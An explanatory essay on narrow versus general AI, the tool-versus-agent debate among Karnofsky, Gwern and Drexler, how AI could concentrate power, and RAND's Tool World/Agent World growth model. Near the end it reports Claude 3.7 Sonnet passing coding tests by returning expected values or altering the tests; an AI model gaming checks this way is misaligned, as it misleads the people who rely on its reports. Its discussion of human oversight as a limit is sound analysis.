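# Narrow or general AI: what markets, armies and costs favour, and who gains power

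## What narrow and general AI mean, and how either could concentrate power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A program that only reads number plates is narrow AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is called general, or general-purpose, AI because it can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, translating it and writing the software that files it. Companies, government departments and armed forces can now buy either, sometimes for the same job. Their choice affects the price and quality of the work, and also who depends on whom, because AI can change how many suppliers a buyer can turn to, how many subordinates a leader needs, and how much a government can do without anyone's consent.

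### How many tasks, and how much supervision

A narrow model does one task, or works in one field, because its developers trained it for that. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers collect examples with known answers (past loans, say, and whether each borrower repaid) and train the model to reproduce those answers, hoping that it will also get new cases right. A general-purpose model learns from broad data instead. One common method is to hide words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill them in. What it learns this way lets it do many kinds of task without being retrained for each.

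Whether a model counts as narrow or general depends on the test. Wang and colleagues go by origin, so a general-purpose model that someone later fine-tunes (trains further on a smaller set of examples) for a single prediction task still counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, go by ability. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Ability takes precedence over this rule, so a model that can only transcribe speech is excluded even if its training took ten times that much computing, as is one that can only play chess or forecast the weather. A language model that lost every skill but one in fine-tuning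 would therefore be general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' test but not by the Commission's.

Generality also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues, in an influential scheme for grading progress in AI, sorted systems into "narrow" and "general". The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection, made in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), that two categories are too few. They grade generality from 0 to 5, where 1 is mastery of a single task and 5 is the whole range of human cognitive work. They grade autonomy, meaning how much a system does without supervision, on a separate scale, and their scores for four systems show why.

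| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering in a chat window only | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a browser and other tools | 3 | 3 |

A chess engine belongs beside AlphaGo because it chooses every move itself but can only play its game. The self-driving car has the most autonomy of the four, but it can only drive. The chatbot can handle a far wider range of tasks than the car, but it needs a person to ask questions and act on the answers. A similar language model becomes a general agent when it has tools and can run through a long series of steps. It is no broader than the chatbot on this scale, but it depends less on its user. The scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, and both language models are now old, so the order matters more than the numbers.

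The terms "tool AI" and "agent" describe this difference in supervision. Tool AI informs or assists a person who decides and acts. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool in production, while developers increasingly aim at agents that could take an instruction as loose as "make $1 million" on a retail website and work out the rest. A tool can be general, like a chatbot that only answers, and an agent can be narrow, like the self-driving car. The same model can also serve as either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how developers could give the user a larger or smaller part in the same research request without changing the model, its tools or its surroundings. The paper therefore treats autonomy as a design decision,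 though writers on AI disagree about whether tools can survive competition from agents.

Buyers often hope that a narrow system will be more controllable, meaning that people can better predict, limit, correct and stop what it does. Narrowness does help with prediction. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions developers give an AI to a contract that cannot foresee every case, and looser tasks leave more cases unforeseen. But a system with a narrow job can still be hard to correct. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a self-driving car's actions on the road are hard or impossible to reverse.

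### Where the limit sits

People who call an AI system narrow may mean any of three things. The model may be narrow because of its training. The deployment may be narrow because the builders have restricted the system to fixed tasks, tools or steps, whatever model it uses. Or the permission may be narrow because a contract, policy or technical safeguard limits who may use the model and for what.

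These limits do not always occur together in practice, since a general technology can be deployed for a very narrow task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents built on language models. One team's system helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and obtain it. The system looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent works by itself within each step, but it cannot change the order of the steps or set itself a different objective. A second language model call scores confidence in each response, and experts receive the doubtful ones along with a random sample of the rest.

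Permission to use a language model for insurance paperwork may also cover marketing or writing software, in which case only the workflow's design limits the model to paperwork. A supplier could also forbid all medical uses, and the workflow would then have to stop, even if its builders had carefully restricted it to paperwork.

In practice, these limits differ in who can remove them. Widening a narrow model takes data, computing and skilled people; Wang and colleagues say that such a model usually has to be rebuilt from scratch for a new task. The owner of a narrow deployment may be able to widen it in an afternoon by adding a tool or deleting a step. Whoever granted a narrow permission can loosen it for a favoured customer or tighten it for everyone. The reliability of a promise that "the system only does X" therefore depends on which kind of limit enforces it.

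Even judging how narrow or general a deployment is can be hard. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 software tools that agents can use. It separates narrow-purpose tools, which give access to a particular platform or store of data, from general-purpose ones such as a web browser, through which an agent can reach almost anything. A language model sorted the tools. Six human experts, who each labelled 100 tool servers, agreed with it 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after adjusting for chance.

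### What a buyer gains from narrowness, and gives up

Cost is the most obvious reason to want a narrow model. A small model that does one job needs less computing each time it runs, and the savings add up over millions of runs. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance on processors the company already owned, because a leading commercial model would have cost too much at that volume. But most of the interviewed teams found the cost of even an expensive model negligible compared with the salaries of the nurses and senior engineers whose time it saved.

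Reliability is a stronger reason, because a buyer can test a narrow system properly. Wang and colleagues explain that the evaluator knows what the system is for, can define the range of inputs it will meet, and can hold back cases with known outcomes to check its answers; another evaluator can repeat the test and should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators fall back on broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores for those are often only weakly related to performance on a particular job. Restricting the model to a fixed sequence of steps makes it easier to test, but only partly solves the problem. The insurance team learned of many errors late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

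When one company trains a general-purpose model, another adapts it and a third sells the product, it is hard to establish who is liable for a harmful mistake, so a cautious buyer may prefer a narrow system with one identifiable maker. European law also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. A developer that trains a pure transcription model avoids these duties. Most buyers would avoid them even if they chose a general-purpose model, because in the Commission's reading a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The law therefore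 gives developers much more reason to build narrow models than it gives a hospital or a bank to buy them.

An army or a hospital may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its data to an outside company's servers. That favours a model that runs on the buyer's own machines, which is often small and specialised but need not be. Three of the 20 teams used open models, which anyone can download and run, partly because of rules against sharing sensitive data. The team with the medical records instead signed a contract that stops the model's supplier from training on them. This costs less than having its own model, but it protects the records only if the supplier keeps its word.

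A general-purpose model, however, offers both supplier and buyer economies of scope, the savings from producing many things together. The supplier spreads one large training cost over thousands of uses. The buyer can try a new task by writing new instructions, where a narrow model would need fresh data and more training. Specialised models are also harder to keep up to date. Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning ties them to one version of a base model, so each upgrade requires costly retraining. These teams are a small and favourable sample (the study looked for systems that had reached real users, and took place between April and November 2025), but their reasoning does not depend on which models were best that year. It suggests that many buyers will want a general-purpose model inside a narrow deployment, which gives them much of the reliability of narrow AI but leaves them dependent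 on the model's supplier.

### Three kinds of concentrated power

Power becomes more concentrated when important decisions need the agreement of fewer people or bodies. AI can cause this in a market, inside an organisation, or between a state and its citizens.

Market concentration is the share of a market that its few largest suppliers hold. Generality increases it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reasons that a technology which feeds into most cognitive work, and which companies can sell worldwide from one place, leaves room for more market power than any earlier wave of automation. In his worst case, which he considers unlikely, the leading AI companies could punish a firm or a country by cutting off access. He adds that this depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. The market for language models is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)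 cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of these models through programming interfaces. That figure excludes narrow models and models that companies run on their own machines, so it overstates any hold the three have on AI as a whole.

The more people a leader needs, the more limited the leader's power is within an organisation. A general needs pilots and a tax office needs inspectors, any of whom can object, delay or leak. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators now rely on other people, but might stop needing them. Narrow AI can replace a whole category of subordinates if they all do one kind of work. General AI could replace people in many different posts at once, including their supervisors.

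A state's power over its citizens grows when it can watch or sanction them more easily and they can resist less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to surveillance and to automated administration, which removes human discretion from enforcement, and notes that democracies have been buying surveillance technology too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists checks on state power, including voting, protest, civil disobedience and juries that refuse to convict. Surveillance does not require a general-purpose model, since a system that only recognises faces is enough to make people hesitate to protest.

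One kind of concentration can rise while another falls. Suppose a welfare ministry checks claims with a single company's model. When cheaper models appear, the ministry divides the work equally among twelve local firms, each with a narrow system. In the same reform, it dismisses the caseworkers who used to sign every refusal and could decline to sign. The market is now far less concentrated, but the minister needs fewer people's agreement to cut off benefits, and claimants have no caseworker left to persuade. The opposite can also happen. A dominant supplier that forbids police to use its model to track demonstrators restrains the state, but no voter gave it that veto.

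The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither limited nor wide access to powerful AI is safe by default, because a few organisations with it might gain disproportionate authority, while wide access raises the problem of monitoring what everyone does with it. It also warns against treating concentration as proof of catastrophe, since anyone who predicts a catastrophe must still explain why the means of correction would fail. The AI doesn't have to malfunction either, as every system in the welfare ministry could work exactly as its operators intended.

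Two questions therefore matter for any particular system: what pushed the buyer or seller towards narrow or general AI, and who gained or lost the ability to decide or to refuse? In the insurance workflow, the motive is fairly clear, because the team wanted reliable paperwork and kept experts in the process to get it. It is harder to say who gained or lost power. Nurses can still add their own judgement, but whoever writes the sequence of steps now settles much of what reaches them, and the organisation relies on a supplier that could change its model or its terms. Pan and colleagues interviewed the people who built the systems, so how patients fared is unknown.

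## Do tools lose to agents? Gwern against Drexler

Having people check an AI system's work takes time and adds to wage costs. Since 2012, people who write about AI have disagreed about whether an organisation such as a hospital can still afford these checks once a competitor has dropped its own.

### A tool instead of an agent

The dispute began with Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend the institute. The institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a machine to pursue some measure of success with enormous power, and wanted to find a safe measure. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred leading experts had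 checked the measure, and he thought the institute had neglected a safer design.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve a given aim. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so he reasoned that they could leave out the second step even in a very intelligent system. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all software already did.

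Critics disputed that last claim. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, because asking a person would be more trouble than it was worth. People notice software that offers them options and overlook software that acts without asking. A more serious problem is that the user may be unable to judge the advice. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, the doctor may have to take the prediction on trust.

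*Tools want to become agents*, a short blog post, adds that a tool's own advice might remove the human from the process. The AI is one of the means a user has for carrying out a plan, so the best plan may be to let it act directly. A reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. This worry depends on a very capable planner with a very free choice of plans, so it hardly applies to a route finder.

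Karnofsky anticipated the objection that AGI would have to improve itself, and so become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. He also expected people to say that AGI would have to act in order to gather data, and replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend what to collect next. It was harder to answer the objection that people might build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky did not rule this out, so tools could be safer and still need protection from competition. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

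### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent essayist Gwern argues that people who rely on tools will lose to people who use agents, because agents will be better at both acting and learning. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to switch to agents falls on the people who build and buy AI.

Agents act faster because they do not wait for approval, and the better the AI, the more speed a firm gains by removing the person who checks it. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Removing the manager makes the process only 11% faster. If a better program prepares the order in 54 seconds, the manager's minute is more than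 half the total time, and removing her more than doubles the speed.

The person's contribution may also shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and chose among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing the opening moves.

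Speed and accuracy are reasons to make AI autonomous, but they don't favour generality, since a chess program is fast and accurate but does only one job. Gwern quotes a separate argument for generality from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a modern economy contains too many tasks, changing too quickly, for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them. This is a good reason to want a general-purpose model, but a chatbot that only answers questions would meet much of the need.

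The less familiar half of Gwern's case is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choices. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to work on a hard question. It can also choose which examples to train on, help design its successor and, if it can act outside the computer, decide which experiments to run. Gwern expects a system that makes these choices well to outperform one that passively receives the data people supply.

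The gain can be very large. Suppose engineers want to know the temperature at which a component starts to fail, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They need on the order of 1,000 tests if they choose temperatures at random, but only about 10 if they repeatedly test the midpoint and discard the half of the range that the result rules out. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real data are messier.

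The Go program AlphaGo is a more realistic example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the records did not contain. Experts avoid gross mistakes, so a model that has learned only from their records may respond badly the first time somebody makes one.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to give answers, so it can do whatever the tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and it compares abilities but not costs. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing to train. A buyer must also consider the damage from wrong actions.

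The learning argument supports autonomy less than it seems to, because most of these choices happen inside the computer. A system could select its own training examples, spend longer on hard questions and still leave the final decision to a doctor. Only experiments on the outside world, or on users, require the kind of freedom that makes a system hard to control. The argument also doesn't show that the system must be general, since AlphaGo gained all its strength within a single game.

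Gwern concludes that tool AI is an unstable equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. If every firm in a market uses tools, and the first to adopt an agent becomes faster and better informed, the others must follow or lose business. Gwern allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together, could slow this, but expects the pressure to remain. Its strength depends on the task. A firm gains little from acting sooner if its customers are content to wait, and it may lose a great deal if mistakes are expensive. A rule binding all competitors would also remove the first firm's reason to switch, as long as they all obeyed it. Gwern does not estimate the gain for a whole economy, which researchers at RAND later tried to model.

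### General ability from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the services customers want from AI, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. Drexler's model of a safe service is translation, in which the system receives a text, returns another and stops. A system with a narrow job like this can still have broad knowledge. Knowing chemistry, history and psychology might help it translate better, but would not give it any other work.

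To handle Bostrom's remaining problem, endless new tasks, Drexler proposes a service that develops other services. Together, the systems can eventually take on any task, although no single one can. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One system interprets the request and prompts the hospital to clarify anything ambiguous. Others propose a design, build and test the software, and later monitor it in use and upgrade it. The finished scan reader does not contain the systems that built it and cannot rewrite itself.

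AI research also consists of tasks that people do, and AI can gradually automate them, so Drexler thinks AI could improve very fast without any agent that redesigns itself. A general agent would need all the same abilities in one system, where people could not easily inspect or test them separately, and it would offer customers no service they could not get from separate systems. Developers can also set some of those separate systems to look for flaws in what others propose.

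Gwern lists Drexler's report as a case that narrow tool AI will win economically, which makes the two writers seem to disagree more than they do. Drexler's services include agents, as long as each has a limited job. He objects to a general agent that modifies itself and has open-ended goals. He thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to and advanced services would make AGI easier to build. So he does not claim that his safer arrangement is stable either.

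Drexler's argument supports the claim that a collection of AI services can have general ability even if no single service does. The argument is weakest on cost. He acknowledges the criticism that many specialized systems might be expensive to develop, and large language models have strengthened that criticism, because one model can now serve many uses. We also can't infer much about market concentration from the division into services, because one company could own them all.

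### Trading, driving and diagnosis

Gwern and Drexler both expect speed to favour direct control by AI in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Drexler expects the same in missile guidance. Gwern calculates that if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its program becomes. But the winning agent can be very simple. A commenter under *Tools want to become agents* describes these trading programs as neither complex nor adaptive in any general way, and "mostly just fast". Their speed also makes them hard to correct, and Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of how losses can mount before people understand the problem.

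The disagreement starts with a firm's senior decisions, such as which markets to enter and how much risk to take. Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could offer excellent options instead, and that even a hurried executive could pick one by instinct. The history of advanced chess suggests that the executive's choice might eventually make things worse. But unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, a firm's owners may disagree about how much risk is worth taking. A person who settles that question does more than slowly check a calculation. Drexler adds that senior people will not want to give up their authority.

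He is probably right, but if AI takes over the routine decisions, those leaders will also have fewer subordinates able to object. A tool can strengthen a leader too. In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that even a superintelligent system that only answered questions would give its operator immense power.

A good tool may not satisfy its users. Gwern observes that people would rather arrive without having driven than get good advice from Google Maps. A self-driving car has to act for itself, since no passenger could approve each movement of the steering wheel, but this narrow agent doesn't need to learn on its own. Drexler describes how the manufacturer can collect experience from the whole fleet, train an improved version centrally and test it before release. With a thousand cars, experience accumulates a thousand times as fast, and each car bears a thousandth of the shared cost. The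 car gets much of the benefit of learning from action, while the manufacturer decides when its behaviour changes. This also favours large manufacturers, because a company with more cars learns faster.

Google Maps is less passive than Karnofsky supposed. So many drivers follow its suggestions that it changes the traffic it predicts, and routes that are best for each driver can leave all of them slower. Gwern also reasons that Google must constantly test changes on its users and keep those that increase use, which would make Google Maps a "secret agent" working for traffic and advertising revenue. That stretches the word "agent", because the company's staff set the tests and the aim. Still, drivers approve only their own routes, not the effect on a neighbourhood when thousands take the same short cut.

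Tools have a better chance in medical diagnosis than in the other two cases. A doctor's few minutes of review rarely affect how soon a patient recovers, so by Amdahl's law a hospital has less reason to remove the doctor than a trading firm has to remove a trader. The review may also be a legal requirement. Drexler makes this point about biomedical research, where ethics, regulation and the institutions' own rules require oversight, and he counts that oversight as part of the job. Hospitals still have some incentive to automate, because they would save the doctor's salary. If doctors came to overrule the system's right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones, as happened with chess players, the medical case for keeping them would weaken too.

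The learning argument also applies to diagnosis, because a system that can order the next blood test or scan will learn more than one that only reads old records. But Karnofsky's answer works well here, because the system can recommend the test and leave the doctor to decide whether it is worth the expense and discomfort.

The discussion under *Tools want to become agents* includes an imaginary medical robot that travels the world treating anyone who asks. The person who proposed the example would not call the robot an agent until it started on nutrition or clean water programmes. But a robot that treats patients without supervision already has a great deal of autonomy, and starting those programmes would make it more general. A hospital might well want autonomy without generality, and neither Amdahl's law nor the history of chess gives it a reason to want both.

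### Does intelligence come from acting or predicting?

Most of Gwern's technical examples predate today's language models, and the way those models are trained raises an objection. A language model gets much of its ability from learning to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, without choosing the text or any experiments. In early chatbots such as GPT-3.5, this stage used nearly all the computing, and a lighter second round of training turned the predictor into a useful assistant. If most of the intelligence comes from fixed data, an agent may be faster than a tool without being much cleverer, and people who prefer tools need not accept worse judgement. Developers have since made much more use of training by trial and reward, which is closer to what Gwern described, but they still begin with a predictor.

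The usual reply is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. People with aims wrote most of the text that models are trained on, so a model that predicts it well also learns to imitate someone pursuing an aim. Gwern had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour in tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at this imitation. A short program can then turn the model into an agent by giving it a goal, running its output as a command, adding the result to the text and prompting it to continue. Programmers were trying this within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in 2020.

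The objection and the reply are compatible, because prediction can supply most of a tool's intelligence and the tool can still be a small step away from an agent. Together they suggest that these systems get their generality largely from the text they are trained on and much of their autonomy from the software around the model. That makes tool AI less secure than Karnofsky hoped. He was right that programmers can leave out the step that carries out the action, but the customer can often put it back. Once a capable predictor is on sale, it remains a tool only as long as its deployment or permissions prevent customers from doing that.

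### What the products of 2025 and 2026 bear out

AI companies have moved towards agents, as Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, collects announcements from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft devoted its developer conference to agents, and Google announced one that can watch a user do a task once and then plan similar tasks. The page says companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. The page is advocacy, and announcements show what companies hoped to sell rather than what customers did with it.

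Tests of ability support the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. When models can work alone for longer, waiting for a person to approve each step accounts for more of the delay.

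The prediction that tool users will lose has less support. None of this evidence compares the profits of firms that use agents with those of similar firms that use tools, and many buyers confine their agents to fixed steps, like the insurance team whose experts still receive the doubtful cases. Model errors in 2025 help explain this caution. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked to write software, sometimes passed the tests by returning the expected values or by altering the tests. In advanced chess the human became the weak point, but a programmer who caught these errors was still improving the result. If later models need less correction, the case for keeping the programmer will weaken, as Gwern expects.

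Drexler's forecast was also only partly right. He correctly predicted that customers would buy limited services, and the automation of AI research that he expected has begun. In July 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It, two OpenAI researchers claimed to have used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. But he expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised systems, and companies have trained general-purpose models and then restricted them to particular jobs. The insurance workflow looks like one of his services from the outside, but it runs on a general-purpose model.

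## RAND's estimate of what an economy loses by keeping AI a tool

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American policy institute, estimates what AI agents could add to a whole economy, whereas Gwern's argument was about competing firms. Sytsma compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and can multiply. On average, Agent World grows by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. Sytsma doesn't forecast or recommend either world, but aims to show governments roughly how much income they would give up by keeping AI a tool, so that they can weigh it against the dangers of agents.

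### Who counts as a worker

Both economies produce goods and services from physical capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology, which here means the knowledge that makes each worker more productive. In Tool World, only people count as labour:

Y = Kᵅ(AH)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is technology and H is the number of human workers. Sytsma sets α, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.35. Agent World adds a number of AI agents, N:

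Y = Kᵅ[A(H + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. Sytsma varies it from 1 to 10, because an agent could work around the clock and perhaps faster than a person. Much of the result depends on the plus sign, which makes agents perfect substitutes for people, so a shortage of human workers never limits what the economy gains by adding agents. If agents outnumbered people nine to one and were equally productive, effective labour would be ten times as large, and output about 4.5 times as large, before any increase in capital.

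Tool World is more restricted than its name suggests, because AI does not appear in its production function. Tools raise output only by helping researchers, about 0.5% of the workforce, to improve technology. In the model, a nurse with a diagnostic program or a clerk with a chatbot produces no more than before. This helps explain why tools add only 0.2 percentage points to the 1.8% annual growth that Sytsma projects without AI.

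Sytsma describes Tool World as a world of narrow, specialised systems and Agent World as one with artificial general intelligence, but neither equation has a term for generality. General tools such as chatbots and narrow agents such as self-driving taxis fit neither world. The model therefore compares AI that can replace anyone with AI that helps only researchers, and we can't use it to estimate what an economy would lose by choosing narrow models over general-purpose ones.

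### How computing power becomes workers and researchers

The simulated economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output each year on computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper a year. A conversion rate, χ, determines how many agents this hardware can run. Sytsma measures computing in petaFLOP-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The most efficient agents in the simulations need about 100 petaFLOP-days, roughly what a computer matching one common estimate of the human brain's speed would use in a working year. The least efficient need a thousand times as much.

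From some date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves. The equations represent this by letting each unit of hardware run more agents as hardware gets cheaper. In the fastest case, halving the price of hardware doubles the number of agents each unit runs. The same money also buys twice as many units, so it pays for four times as many agents.

Agents can do both research and ordinary work. The level of technology, A, increases each year by λRAᵠ, where R is research effort and λ is a constant, which Sytsma chooses so that technology starts out growing by 0.9% a year. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, an AI researcher does the work of between 1 and 20 human researchers, according to Sytsma's table of values, although the model description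 gives a maximum of 10. The equation for Agent World leaves out the productivity gain from tools, so its human researchers work without AI assistants.

### A thousand runs, and a few explosions

Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
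|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Sytsma's text gives the last figure as three, 3.6 and nearly four, so the table's 3.55 is the better guide. Even that is much higher than the typical result. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year for 20 years becomes 3.1 times as large, and one that grows by 2.0% becomes 1.5 times as large, a ratio of only about 2.1. At the median growth rates, the ratio is about 1.7.

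A minority of runs with explosive growth accounts for the difference. If Agent World finished 1.7 times as large as Tool World in nine runs out of ten, and 20 times as large in the tenth, the average ratio would be about 3.5. Sytsma reports that Agent World finished several orders of magnitude ahead in some runs, and a single thousandfold gap would raise the average across all 1,000 runs by about 1.

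Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, though only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs were inefficient and short of computing power. The missing AI assistants may also have contributed. A real country that allowed agents could also keep using tools, so it should rarely do worse than one that allowed only tools.

How far Agent World pulled ahead depended most on the conversion rate from computing to agents, which Sytsma classes as "highly speculative", with no direct evidence behind it. It also depended heavily on the share of output spent on hardware. The range for that share runs from close to recent spending, which Sytsma puts at about 0.36% of world output, to a level resembling a wartime mobilisation. If the simulations covered that range evenly, the economy in the average run spent about 5% of its output on AI hardware, about fourteen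 times the recent share.

Sytsma also finds that growth accelerates dramatically only in runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and suggests that countries which adopt agents partially may get only a fraction of the benefits. The simulations don't really support this suggestion. The share of agents was high in runs where they happened to be cheap and plentiful, not because a government chose it, and those conditions would also have raised growth in the rest of the economy. To learn how much growth a country would lose through partial adoption, Sytsma would have to rerun the same simulations with a cap on the share of agents.

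### If some work still needs people

Sytsma's model seems to have attracted no published critique so far, but other economists reject its central assumption that agents can substitute perfectly for people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume instead that production consists of many essential tasks, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. On their preferred assumptions, if machines could do an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the rest of the work would be no easier than before. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI find that it complements human workers, and that Agent World would grow much more slowly if this remained true.

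Weak links do not rule out very fast growth. Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern, but nearly 10% by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Their paper is preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks industries had automated in the past.

The two models also differ on how quickly research gets harder. Both take φ from the same study by Bloom and colleagues, but Sytsma uses 0.45 and Jones and Tonetti use −2. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) also uses a figure from that study, equivalent to about −2. In the equation above, after technology doubles, keeping its growth rate constant takes about 1.5 times as many researchers with Sytsma's value and eight times as many with Jones and Tonetti's. Sytsma describes a positive φ as an obstacle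 to research, so the sign in the printed equation may be a mistake, but even −0.45 would require only 2.7 times as many researchers. With φ at −2, a vast workforce of AI researchers would improve technology much less than it does in Agent World.

Surveyed economists expect a smaller gap than Sytsma's. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked them about several levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, economists expected about 2% in the slow scenario, while AI experts expected 5.3% in the rapid one. The economists' gap of 1.5 points is well below the median of 2.6 in Sytsma's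 simulations. However, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

The Tool World estimate may also be too low. Karger and colleagues review forecasts that do not assume AI agents can replace everyone. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The OECD expects it to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. These measures differ somewhat, but if the OECD is right, an economy could gain considerably more than Tool World's 0.2 points without Agent World's workforce.

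Sytsma also assumes that workers replaced by agents can move smoothly to other work or enjoy their leisure, and that the change provokes no political backlash. Sytsma's later paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), notes that electricity and the internet took a long time to have their full effect. AI looks similar so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If Agent World's extra growth started five years late, its lead in 2045 at the median rates would shrink from about 1.7 times to 1.5.

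The assumption that agents are safe is harder to separate from the rest of the model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking ultimately limits growth, because even if AI did 99% of the work, people would still need to oversee the remaining 1%. If one inspector can supervise 50 agents, a country with 100 million workers could never safely use more than 5 billion agents, even if every worker became an inspector. Agent World escapes this limit only if its agents are safe without anyone checking them.

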